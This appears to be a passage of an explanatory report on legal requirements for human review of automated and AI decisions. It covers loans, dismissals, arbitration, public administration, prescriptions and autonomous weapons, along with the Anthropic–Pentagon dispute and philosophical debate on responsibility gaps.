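The lender has to provide that review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The act does not define the phrase, though the attorney general has to issue rules on reviews by January 2027. A lender could argue that an hour of an officer's time is unreasonable for a $500 loan, which might leave the borrowers with the smallest loans with the weakest right to human review.

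Insurers that comply with the state's separate rules on algorithms count as complying with the Colorado act. Most healthcare providers and health insurers are exempt except when they act as employers. Colorado patients therefore can't rely on the act for a review of most treatment refusals, the kind of decision that California reserves for clinicians.

Only the attorney general can enforce the right to a review. Before going to court, he usually has to give a company 60 days to fix the violation, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 40% of one employee's time.

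A court order delays enforcement further. A lawsuit challenges the earlier Colorado AI law that this act replaced, and the US Department of Justice joined it in April 2026. Legal 500 reports that on 27 April the court approved an agreement covering both laws. The plaintiff has 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to ask for a preliminary injunction, which would suspend enforcement during the case. The attorney general cannot act on any violation that occurs before the court rules on that request or within 14 days after the ruling.

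Suppose Colorado adopts the rules on 1 January 2027, the plaintiff files for an injunction on 29 January and the court refuses it on 1 April. The attorney general could then act only on violations after 15 April. If a lender ignored an applicant's request for review in February, she would have had a legal right to one, but nobody could enforce it, because the attorney general couldn't act on a violation that early and the act doesn't let individuals sue. She could still sue under other laws, for example if she thought the lender had discriminated against her.

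California's privacy rules also allow for appeals, and a business that offers a qualifying human appeal may not have to let people opt out of an automated decision. This could work well for an applicant who wants a quick answer and has time to appeal, but it is bad for a tenant who will lose the flat before anyone reads her appeal.

### One reviewer with several jobs

None of these duties makes the human's purpose fully clear. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price identify nine roles that a person in an automated process may have. The examples below apply them to a bank.

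| Role | Purpose | What a loan officer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Improve individual decisions | Notice that a debt belongs to someone else |
| Resilience | Limit the damage when the system fails | Stop the software when it starts refusing everyone |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Write down why the bank refused |
| Dignitary | Treat the person affected with respect | Hear the applicant before refusing |
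| Accountability | Take responsibility | Sign the decision and answer for it |
| Stand-in | Show that a human was involved | Appear in the bank's policy as its human check |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Hold refusals overnight |
| Warm body | Preserve a human job | Keep a post that a union agreement protects |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | Explain a score on the telephone |

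Crootof and colleagues warn lawmakers against assuming that adding a person to a machine will make up for whatever the machine lacks. They call this the MABA-MABA trap, after lists that engineers once made of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A person and a machine working together can have faults that neither has alone, so they recommend regulating the whole system, including the reviewer's training, workload and tools.

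In the press release on SB 947 from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, McNerney argues that humans must control AI, while Lorena Gonzalez, president of the union federation that sponsored the bill, appeals to the dignity of work. The release also mentions workers fired by mistake. Somebody would probably have to talk to a worker to protect her dignity, and somebody would have to check the data to correct mistakes. SB 947 doesn't require a conversation or data from another source.

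The law gives the human reviewer two conflicting jobs: to find support for the employer's decision and to judge whether the software output behind it is misleading. Suppose the decision is a dismissal, and the reviewer finds two poor evaluations and one colleague who thinks the software is wrong. The evaluations are enough if he sees his task as justifying the decision, but if he sees it as correcting errors, he has to follow up on what the colleague told him. His employer may prefer the first approach because it lets the dismissal go ahead.

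Making a loan officer personally responsible for bad loans may also discourage him from overriding the software, even though the law requires that he have the authority to do so. He will have to explain himself if he overrides a refusal and the borrower defaults, but the bank will probably never find out if he follows the software and loses a good customer.

The AI Act's oversight duties can also compete for an overseer's time. One person may have to watch for malfunctions across thousands of decisions and also be ready to reverse any one of them. Reading a file closely for half an hour may help him correct that decision, but he is not watching the other refusals meanwhile. Nothing in these laws prevents an employer or bank from giving the two tasks to different people, but hiring a second person costs more than assigning both tasks to the first.

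### The same dismissal in California and Italy

Suppose Ana collects goods for orders in a warehouse, where software scores her by the time between scans. For six weeks she also trains new colleagues, which the scanner doesn't record. Her score falls below the cut-off, and the software recommends dismissing her. The table shows how SB 947 and Article 41 would probably treat four responses by her employer, assuming both laws are in force and the employer gives any notices they require.

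| What the employer does | California's SB 947 | Italy's Article 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the software send the dismissal letter | Unlawful | Dismissal void |
| Has a manager compare the score with the scanner log and sign | Probably lawful | Probably void |
| Has an assistant gather evaluations that support the score, then dismisses her automatically | Arguably lawful | Void |
| Has a manager with full authority hear Ana, consider the training and dismiss her anyway | Lawful | Complies with Article 41 |

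California and Italian law differ most clearly on the manager who compares the score with the log. In California, he has corroborated the output with the data that produced it, which the law allows. Ana's lawyer could argue that a decision based only on the system's score and data relies "solely" on the system. A court would then have to decide how much a human must add before sole reliance becomes primary reliance. In Italy, the employer would struggle to show that the manager made the decision, because he may have full authority on paper but hasn't used any independent judgement.

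The assistant did more work than this manager but had no power to decide. SB 947 assigns the reviewer a task and lets him block the output if he finds it misleading, but someone else may make the decision. Article 41 requires a person with real authority to make it. A dismissal in Italy therefore can't be upheld if nobody weighed the evidence, however good it is. In California, a manager's authority is not enough if the employer relied primarily on the score and nobody corroborated it.

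California's privacy rules could produce a third result if they cover Ana's employer. The manager looked only at the score and the log, so he probably hasn't analysed other relevant information and would not count as a qualifying reviewer. The employer would then have had to notify Ana beforehand and offer her an opt-out or, if an exception applied, an appeal. The same fifteen-minute review could satisfy SB 947 while the dismissal still counted as automated under the privacy rules.

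The consequences differ even more than the tests. Under SB 947, the civil penalty is $500 per violation, according to the National Law Review. The labor commissioner can order temporary relief, and public prosecutors can seek injunctions and punitive damages, but the law doesn't make the dismissal void. In Italy, a worker whose dismissal is void can normally get her job back and at least five months' pay in compensation.

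If a proper review takes a manager two hours at $40 an hour, it costs $80. If the $500 penalty were the only risk, a Californian employer would save money by skipping the review when it expected to pay the penalty in fewer than 16 per cent of cases. If Ana earned €1,800 a month in Italy, the minimum compensation would be €9,000. If the review cost €80, skipping it would save money only if fewer than about 0.9 per cent of such dismissals led to compensation. Punitive damages could make the Californian employer's risk much larger, but a prosecutor would first have to take up the case.

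If a manager hears Ana and dismisses her anyway, neither law protects her from a harsh or mistaken judgement. In Italy, she could still argue under ordinary employment law that the employer had no valid reason to dismiss her. Most private employers in California don't need a reason to dismiss someone, so a worker there may have no comparable claim, even if the manager knew about the training.

If the software had instead rejected Ana's job application, neither SB 947 nor Article 41 would have required anyone to review the rejection. She would have had to rely on the GDPR in Italy or the privacy rules in California. Canella Camaiora's *Artificial intelligence and employment* reports that Italy's data protection authority suggested in July 2026 extending the decree's ban to evaluative decisions. The final text includes performance assessments, but only for people who already have the job.

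## Decisions reserved to judges, officials, licensed professionals and commanders

An employer can choose which manager reviews a dismissal like Ana's. But imposing a prison sentence and prescribing morphine are reserved acts, which by law only people who hold a particular office or licence may perform. If anyone else performs a reserved act, it normally has no legal force, even if the result is exactly what the proper person would have chosen.

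The US Supreme Court applied this idea strictly in *Yovino v. Rizo* (2019). Stephen Reinhardt, a federal appeals judge, had written the majority opinion in an equal pay case, and he and his ten colleagues had all voted. He died eleven days before his court published the ruling. The court counted his vote anyway, because without it the opinion had no majority. The Supreme Court set the ruling aside because judges can change their minds until a decision comes out, and because federal judges "are appointed for life, not for eternity". Reinhardt's colleagues knew his vote more reliably than software is ever likely to predict a judge's vote, but it didn't count because he no longer held office when the appeals court issued its decision.

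### How much an office-holder can delegate

Ministers and judges have always had help with their work, and the law allows much of it. In *Carltona* (1943), a food manufacturer complained that a civil servant rather than the minister had decided to requisition its factory. The English Court of Appeal upheld the order, reasoning that no minister could personally make every decision the law assigns to him, so officials act in his name and he answers to Parliament for what they do.

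That reasoning relies on a chain of people whom the minister can instruct and discipline. Software has no obvious place in the chain, so legislators sometimes give it one. Australia's social security law, for example, treats the output of an approved computer program as a decision by the head of the department.

An American official must consider the evidence before deciding, but people who doubt that he did so can rarely find out. In 1936 traders at the Kansas City stockyards complained that the Secretary of Agriculture had fixed their prices without hearing or reading the evidence. The Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", although subordinates could sift and analyse the evidence. When the case returned in 1941, the court added that the traders' lawyers should never have questioned the Secretary about how he had studied the record. That rule would probably protect an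 official who signed a machine's draft unread.

### Judges and the AI arbitrator

Under Recital 61 of the EU's AI Act, software can support judges, but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". The Act's binding articles require less. They classify as high-risk the systems that help a court research the facts and the law or apply the law to those facts, so these systems will be subject to human oversight requirements from December 2027. Software for purely administrative tasks, such as removing names from published judgments, is not classified as high-risk under this provision.

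Constitutions are a stronger barrier. Germany's Basic Law entrusts judicial power to the judges, so an ordinary statute could not transfer it to a computer. But neither the recital nor the Basic Law specifies how much of a judgment the judge must work out for herself. A judge who adopts a machine's draft after reading it carefully has made the decision. If the machine applies rules as rigidly as language models have in experiments, her court may still become less lenient than it would be without the drafts.

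Arbitration is more flexible because the parties choose by contract who will settle their dispute. On 3 November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large arbitration provider, released an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The AAA had trained the system on more than 1,500 of its past construction awards, according to the law firm Aceris Law. The system is an example of predicted judgement, and Mondaq's *AI arbitrators have now arrived at least in some cases* quotes a description of it as "designed to replicate a human judgment".

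The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes a four-step process, which both parties must agree to use. The parties submit their claims and evidence, then check that the software has summarised them accurately. The software analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award with references to the record. Finally, a human arbitrator trained by the AAA reviews the draft, revises it where necessary and issues the award. The AAA promises that "no case is decided solely by AI".

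The human arbitrator can change the outcome as well as the wording, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* calls the arrangement "a supervised workflow" and not a robot judge. In the terms used earlier, the arbitrator is a gate, because no award exists until he signs. Whether he also has real authority depends on what he reads. Suppose a subcontractor claims $40,000 for extra work, and the software overlooks an email in which the contractor approved it. The draft refusing the claim may still be logical, so the arbitrator will probably sign it unless he also reads the emails.

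The second step is a partial safeguard, since the subcontractor will probably notice if the email is missing from the summary of her case. She has less protection if the summary is right but the draft gives the email too little weight. Limiting the system to disputes about documents also helps, because neither the software nor the arbitrator has to judge whether a witness is lying. The AAA could publish how often arbitrators change the result of a draft, which would show how much they contribute.

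The parties might one day prefer to accept the draft and save the arbitrator's fee. They can't do this in French domestic arbitration, because the law allows only a natural person to act as arbitrator. The American statute does not define "arbitrator", so it is less certain whether they could do it there. Two companies could presumably still agree by contract to pay whatever sum the software produces. But the winner might then have to sue for breach of contract, whereas courts in most countries enforce an arbitrator's award without reopening the dispute. The AAA gives accountability as a reason for keeping a human arbitrator. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* quotes a Mr Barton of the AAA as confirming that a human arbitrator "remains responsible for the decision and the signed award".

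### Four rules for officials

Public authorities make far more decisions than courts do, and many are simple enough to automate. Countries have drawn the limit in different places.

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let authorities issue fully automated decisions, but only if another legal provision permits the automation and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is a choice about what to do once the facts are clear, such as whether to order someone to remove an illegal shed. A margin of assessment is room to make a judgment that courts will not fully re-examine, such as how well a candidate performed in an oral examination. Even when full automation is lawful, the authority must consider relevant facts that a person reports and the software would miss. Section 35a is an ordinary statutory provision, so parliament can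 make exceptions to it in later statutes.

French authorities may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without their control and approval. The Constitutional Council set this limit in decision 2018-765 DC, when it upheld a 2018 law that let authorities base individual decisions on an algorithm alone. A group of senators had objected that officials would be surrendering their powers to software that learns. The council stressed that the software would apply rules and criteria that the authority had defined in advance. The authority must tell people that it used an algorithm, and if they appeal, it can't rely on the algorithm alone again. It must also understand the software well enough to explain to each person, in detail and in intelligible form, how the software handled their case.

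This limits the learning from overrides that Agrawal and colleagues described. An authority could collect a year of its officials' overrides, retrain the software, test it and approve the new version, but it could not let the software adjust itself after each override and keep deciding alone. Even approving each new version may not be enough, because the authority must still be able to explain what the software does.

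In Australia, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) concerned whether a computer-generated letter was a decision. An official had entered details into a template, and the resulting letter told Pintarich that the tax office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest, to settle his debt. He paid, but the office later demanded more interest and argued that it had never decided to waive any. The Federal Court's appeal bench agreed with the office by two to one. The majority held that a decision requires somebody to reach a conclusion through a mental process and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but no official had concluded that the interest should be waived.

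Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with how agencies now make decisions, and that it would be unfair to let an agency disown a letter that any recipient would take for a decision. His point is strong, because the requirement of a human mind protected the tax office and disadvantaged the taxpayer. If an output isn't a decision, a person can't hold the agency to it and may also have difficulty challenging it under laws that let courts review "decisions".

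Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied to federal departments since 2019, requires a human decision based on the likely harm. Departments complete a questionnaire that places each system at one of four impact levels. The software may decide alone at the first two levels, where the effects are small or moderate and likely to be reversible. At the third and fourth, where the effects are serious and hard or impossible to reverse, a human must make the final decision.

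The score also depends on a department's safeguards. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the points available for them may deduct 15 per cent from its impact score. Level three starts just above 50 per cent, so a system that scores 55 per cent falls to level two after the deduction and no longer needs a human decision. Better testing and consultation make mistakes less likely, but they don't make the remaining mistakes easier to reverse for the people who suffer them.

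Suppose the baker asks her town for permission to put four tables on the pavement. The official may weigh noise, room for pushchairs and the liveliness of the street as he sees fit. The town has trained software on his past decisions, and the software predicts that he would refuse. The comparison table shows how each country's approach would apply to her case if it covered such permits.

| Country | May the software refuse her without an official? | Why |
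|---|---|---|
| Germany | No | The official has discretion |
| France | Possibly | The town must control and be able to explain the rules the software learned |
| Australia | Doubtful | Without a law that treats the output as a decision, there may be no decision |
| Canada | Probably | A refusal would have a limited effect and she could apply again |

### Why discretion is the dividing line

If a town must give a parking permit to every resident who owns a car, each application has one right answer, and software that finds it has done everything the law requires of the official. In the baker's case, the law lets the official allow or refuse the tables, so there is no right answer to find, and software can at most correctly predict what he would decide.

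Courts therefore check how an official used his discretion as well as what he decided. In Germany, an official who wrongly believes he has no choice has made a legal error, and a court can annul his refusal even though he could lawfully have refused. English law takes a similar approach. In a 1970 case, British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders and applied for an investment grant. The ministry refused because the cylinders cost about £20 each and its policy excluded items below £25. The House of Lords accepted the policy, but only because the ministry remained willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. A cut-off in a program would need the same exception, with a person available to consider new arguments.

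This line is harder to defend now that machines can predict judgement. If legislators drew it because computers could follow only fixed rules, that reason has weakened. Authorities also have to treat like cases alike, so an official who has refused every café on a narrow street needs a good reason to approve the next. A forecast based on his past decisions therefore comes close to what equal treatment requires, without his day-to-day inconsistency. The margin of assessment in German law is perhaps the hardest to defend, because some of the evaluations it covers, such as how well a civil servant will do in a higher post, are largely predictions, and an authority could measure whether software improves them.

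Discretion over what to do is harder to replace. Suppose the town elects a new council that wants livelier streets. The official can approve the baker's tables the next morning and explain why, while a model of his earlier decisions will keep predicting refusals until the town changes the model. The baker might also offer to take the tables in whenever the school next door closes for the day, and the software has no field for that offer if nobody has made it before.

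A town that wants to automate these permits could ask legislators to replace the discretion with a rule, for instance that cafés may have tables wherever the pavement is more than three metres wide. This would be more honest than treating the forecast as an exercise of discretion. Software could apply the rule on its own, and voters could see it and object to it. The baker with an unusual case would lose the chance to persuade anyone, but she would at least know this in advance.

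### Licences and signatures

Professional licensing reserves an act by forbidding it to everyone except people on a register, who have passed examinations and can lose their place. In the United States, a pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner licensed to administer it. Britain also requires the prescriber's signature. The reservation works because the pharmacist will not hand over the drug without a valid prescription. Even if software recommends the right dose every time, it is not on the register, so its recommendation alone does not entitle a patient to the drug.

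Licensed people can still delegate the preparation. Under US rules on controlled drugs such as morphine, a secretary may write out a prescription for the doctor to sign, and the doctor is responsible for it. Software can do the secretary's work without any change in the law. To sign a prescription electronically, the doctor has to prove her identity in two ways, for example with a password and a physical token that she may not lend to anyone, but this doesn't show that she thought about the patient before signing.

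An American engineer may put her seal on a plan only if she prepared it or had "responsible charge" of the work, which means directing and controlling it. Sealing a finished plan that someone else brings in is called plan stamping, and a licensing board can discipline her for it even if the design is sound. If a machine produced the whole design, she would have to show that she had directed the work and had not merely approved the result.

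Legislators introduced professional licences mainly to keep incompetent people from doing harm, so the professional's signature may become a formality as machines improve. The requirement is easier to repeal for licensed professionals than for judges, because most licensing rules are ordinary statutes. Utah has begun to let software renew some prescriptions.

### Commanders and autonomous weapons

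The law of war also places its duties on people. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to check that the target is military and to call off the attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Defense Department's manual likewise treats the rules on attacks as obligations of persons, not weapons. Weighing civilian deaths against military advantage has no single right answer that a machine could look up. The main dispute is over how long before the weapon fires a person may make this judgment.

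Under US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A comparison by the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) shows that this wording has not changed since 2012.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human to approve every shot, though people often think it does. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator input. The directive permits such weapons under certain conditions. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told reporters that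 it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

Most of the required judgement can come before the attack. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the armed forces receive it. Tests must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will keep to the time, area and other limits its commander intended, and that it will stop or request the operator's input if it cannot. If a commander sends a drone to destroy radars within a ten-kilometre square during the next two hours, her choice of target, place and time may be the only human judgement involved. In Baum and Laux's terms, her role is anticipatory.

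Some supervised weapons don't need the senior approvals, including those that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks. A crew facing twenty missiles, for example, can't approve each shot in time. These defensive weapons are exempt only if they fire at objects such as missiles and not at people.

Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns against autonomous weapons, criticised the department for missing an opportunity to clarify the ambiguous parts of the 2012 text. American officials have defended the word "appropriate" as deliberately flexible, because a missile defence gun and a drone hunting vehicles need different kinds of supervision. That is reasonable, but a directive that sets no minimum gives a commander little help in deciding when she has supervised too little.

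The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon leaves another gap. Such a weapon may engage only targets that an operator has selected, and it needs no senior approval. If software proposes eighty targets and an operator accepts them all in ten minutes, the operator has arguably selected them. *Defining Autonomy*, by the think tank CSIS, argues for treating the software that combines sensor data and chooses targets as a weapon system in its own right. The CJEU addressed a similar problem when it treated a credit score as a decision because lenders followed the score so closely.

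The 2023 directive may soon change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered on 5 June 2026 that it be updated within 90 days. The deadline was 3 September, but no new text appears to be public. In April the Pentagon had also revised its guidance on choosing targets. According to a Bloomberg report published as NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Pentagon now foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move people from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That describes a practice the department could change, and it is stricter than anything the directive requires.

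### The talks in Geneva

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

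The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. A group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called this a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. Opponents of a binding treaty have given up very little, since they can still insist in 2028 that the instrument be voluntary.

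Even a stricter treaty might not require a human decision for every shot. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A gun that shoots down missiles could remain lawful under such rules. The ICRC noted that in October, 163 states backed a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument on these weapons. The Assembly decides by majority, so supporters could pursue a treaty there, but the states most likely to build these weapons could refuse to join.

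### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Defense Department went to court over limits the company had put on military use of its Claude AI models. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. That September the department insisted on having Claude for "all lawful uses", according to Anthropic's account in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

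The directive allows some fully autonomous weapons, so a weapon that had passed both senior reviews could be lawful and still break Anthropic's terms. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, barring contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

Anthropic objects to autonomous weapons on the grounds that current AI models are not reliable enough to use in them safely. It objects to domestic surveillance as a violation of rights, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that the military, not private firms, must make operational decisions, and maintains that the two exceptions concern "high-level usage areas", as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports.

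The Pentagon holds that private companies should not be able to constrain military action. Government lawyers argued that Anthropic's restrictions created uncertainty about how the armed forces could use Claude and might disable military systems during operations. They attributed the designation to the company's refusal to accept contract terms, not to its opinions. The June memorandum extends the Pentagon's position to all companies by ordering agencies to ensure that none can block or disable an AI system the armed forces depend on.

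Courts have split over the two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Judge Rita Lin in California suspended one in March and remarked that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude", according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. In August she ruled that it was "illegal and baseless". In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, which the government opposed on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

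Neither court had to decide whether a human must approve an attack, because both cases concern procurement law and the company's rights. Anthropic's published reason wouldn't settle that question either, because it is based on accuracy and would no longer apply if Anthropic came to consider its models reliable enough. The Red Cross committee's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people makes no exception for accurate ones.

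## Who answers for a decision no person made

If a bank's software wrongly refuses a baker a loan and no officer has read her file, she may not know whom to blame. The managers have never heard of her, and the programmers did not know what the software would do with her application. Some philosophers call this a responsibility gap, because a machine made the decision and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible for the harm. A required human signature, such as an arbitrator's on an AI-drafted award, is supposed to prevent such gaps.

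### The argument for a gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) ties responsibility to control. If someone burns down his house while using a candle normally, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A manufacturer passes control to the user through instructions that describe what the product will do, but nobody can write complete instructions for a machine that changes its behaviour as it learns. Matthias imagines a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and a machine that learns by trial and error is bound to make some errors.

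Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Together, the two papers support this argument:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she had enough control over what caused it and could foresee it.
2. The makers of a learning machine can neither control nor foresee what it will do in a particular case.
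3. The operator who switches it on does not choose the particular act either.
4. The machine chooses the act, but nobody can meaningfully blame or punish a machine.
5. Nobody else had more control or foresight than the makers and the operator.
6. Therefore nobody is responsible for the harm.

Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, whom we don't blame for what their children do after leaving home. He rules out holding the machine responsible because punishment has to make the culprit suffer, in a way that would move us to pity if the culprit turned out to be innocent. His closest comparison is with child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but too immature to bear the blame.

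Much of the software that makes decisions about people doesn't fit this argument. Michigan's benefits system followed fixed rules, and Matthias himself says that the errors of such a program are always the programmer's. In Australia, no person made a decision on each Robodebt case, but investigators still found people at fault. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct 97 times between them.

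A model that learns from data has often stopped learning by the time a bank uses it. The bank can then test it on thousands of old applications and estimate how often it makes mistakes. But the bank can't foresee which applicant the next mistake will harm, and the argument for a gap in responsibility is strongest on this point.

### The wish to punish

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher uses the term "retribution gap" for cases where people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it. He cites experiments in which people punish those who break a group's rules, even at their own expense, and match the punishment to how blameworthy the culprit is. He expects people to look for culprits as robots cause more harm. But robots probably lack the mental capacities that guilt requires, and their makers deserve punishment only if they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent.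 If a large team built the robot, each member's share of the blame may also be very small.

Danaher considers an objection from people who believe wrongdoers should be punished because they deserve it. If nobody deserves punishment for what a robot did, nobody is escaping it, so there may be no moral gap. He replies that the unsatisfied wish to punish is still dangerous, because people may turn on a scapegoat, or lose trust in the law and take revenge themselves. He adds that opponents of retribution might see a chance to win support for other responses to harm.

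*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) offers those opponents some support by questioning whether the intuitions behind the wish to punish deserve the weight that Danaher's argument gives them. Still, the public can find a scapegoat just as easily if its intuitions are mistaken.

Some responsibility gaps may be welcome. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher argues that machines could relieve people of certain painful choices. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients will wrong somebody whatever she does, and she may be better off if she doesn't have to choose. Few loan refusals are tragic in this sense, so the argument gives a bank little excuse for leaving no one responsible for them.

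### Responsibility for switching it on

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, accepts for the sake of argument that responsibility requires control, but argues that deciding to use the machine gives a person enough control. He defines a responsibility gap as a case in which a machine that can act but has no moral agency does something, nobody is responsible for what it did, and a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible.

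By his definition, a person controls an outcome if she can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave it and would not occur if she didn't. A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon controls whether anyone is exposed to the risk of its hitting a wrong target, but not whether it hits a particular one.

A head of lending is in a similar position if she releases software that will refuse 10,000 people a year, about 200 of them wrongly. She can't know that the baker will be one of the 200, but she knows there will be about that many, and the software would refuse none of them if she had not released it.

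Himmelreich limits his argument to people who have a real choice about using the machine, so it covers the head of lending but not a branch officer whom the bank orders to use the software. The case is harder if loan officers had previously made 300 wrongful refusals a year. The bank would then have wronged some applicants whatever the head of lending did, and her decision spared about 100 of them, so it seems harsh to blame her for the other 200.

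Himmelreich can answer that responsibility need not mean blame. It may mean the manager has to explain her choice and perhaps apologise to the baker. This is a good reply to Matthias and Sparrow, but it does not close Danaher's gap, because a manager who tested the software carefully and reduced the number of mistakes was neither reckless nor grossly negligent.

For weapons, a paper from HCSS (2025), a Dutch think tank, also traces responsibility to the decision to deploy. It argues that politicians and commanders are morally responsible if they knew, or should have known, that a weapon was unpredictable and used it anyway.

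Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He regards moral responsibility as a flexible process that can accommodate new kinds of technology. People have already extended it to companies, although not to everyone's satisfaction. Danaher points out that after the 2008 financial crisis, many people were not content with fines on banks and wanted individual bankers punished.

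In *Responsibility gaps and technology*, Oimann and Tollon trace much of this dispute to an older one about the importance of reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude. Two people could therefore agree on everything the head of lending knew and did and still disagree about whether there is a gap. One may think responsibility requires a fitting target for the baker's resentment, while the other thinks it is enough that somebody has to answer her questions.

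### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control over a system that acts without supervision. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons did. The second, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be able to understand its abilities and possible effects, and to see that others may justifiably hold her responsible for those effects.

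Suppose the baker closed her shop for three weeks in March to have an operation. Her sales fell that month and recovered in April. The bank's policy is to disregard short closures due to illness, because it thinks applicants shouldn't suffer for having been ill. But the software uses only monthly sales figures, so it treats the drop in March as a sign of decline and rejects her application.

To test for tracking, the bank could keep the sales figures the same and change the reason for them. The software would refuse the baker whether she had been in hospital or had lost half her customers. The reason matters under the bank's policy but doesn't affect the output, so the refusal fails the tracking condition. The bank could fix this by asking applicants about closures and having the software adjust the figures.

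Tracing depends on what people at the bank and its supplier knew. If the head of lending knew the software couldn't recognise illness, released it anyway and understood that applicants might fairly blame her, the refusal traces back to her. But the necessary knowledge may be divided. The supplier's engineers know the software reads only monthly sales but have never seen the bank's policy on illness. The head of lending wrote the policy and believes the software follows it. If one question to the supplier would have corrected her, she was arguably still capable of understanding the system. If the supplier kept its method secret, the refusal may not trace back to anybody.

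A bank could meet both conditions without employing a loan officer or having anyone read the baker's file. Employing many loan officers would not guarantee that it met either condition.

The tracking condition also leaves open whose reasons the system should follow. A bank that cared only about profit might accept software that refused everyone who had one bad month. The software would track the bank's reasons closely, but not the ones that matter to the baker. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for responsiveness to *moral* reasons, which helps, but somebody still has to decide which moral reasons the designers should build in.

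### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest operator absorbs the public's blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

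One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand at night with unreliable instruments. One of them raised the nose until the aircraft stalled, and it hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected. Press coverage concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, but Elish drew attention to the automation, because of which pilots had little practice at flying by hand before they had to do it in an emergency.

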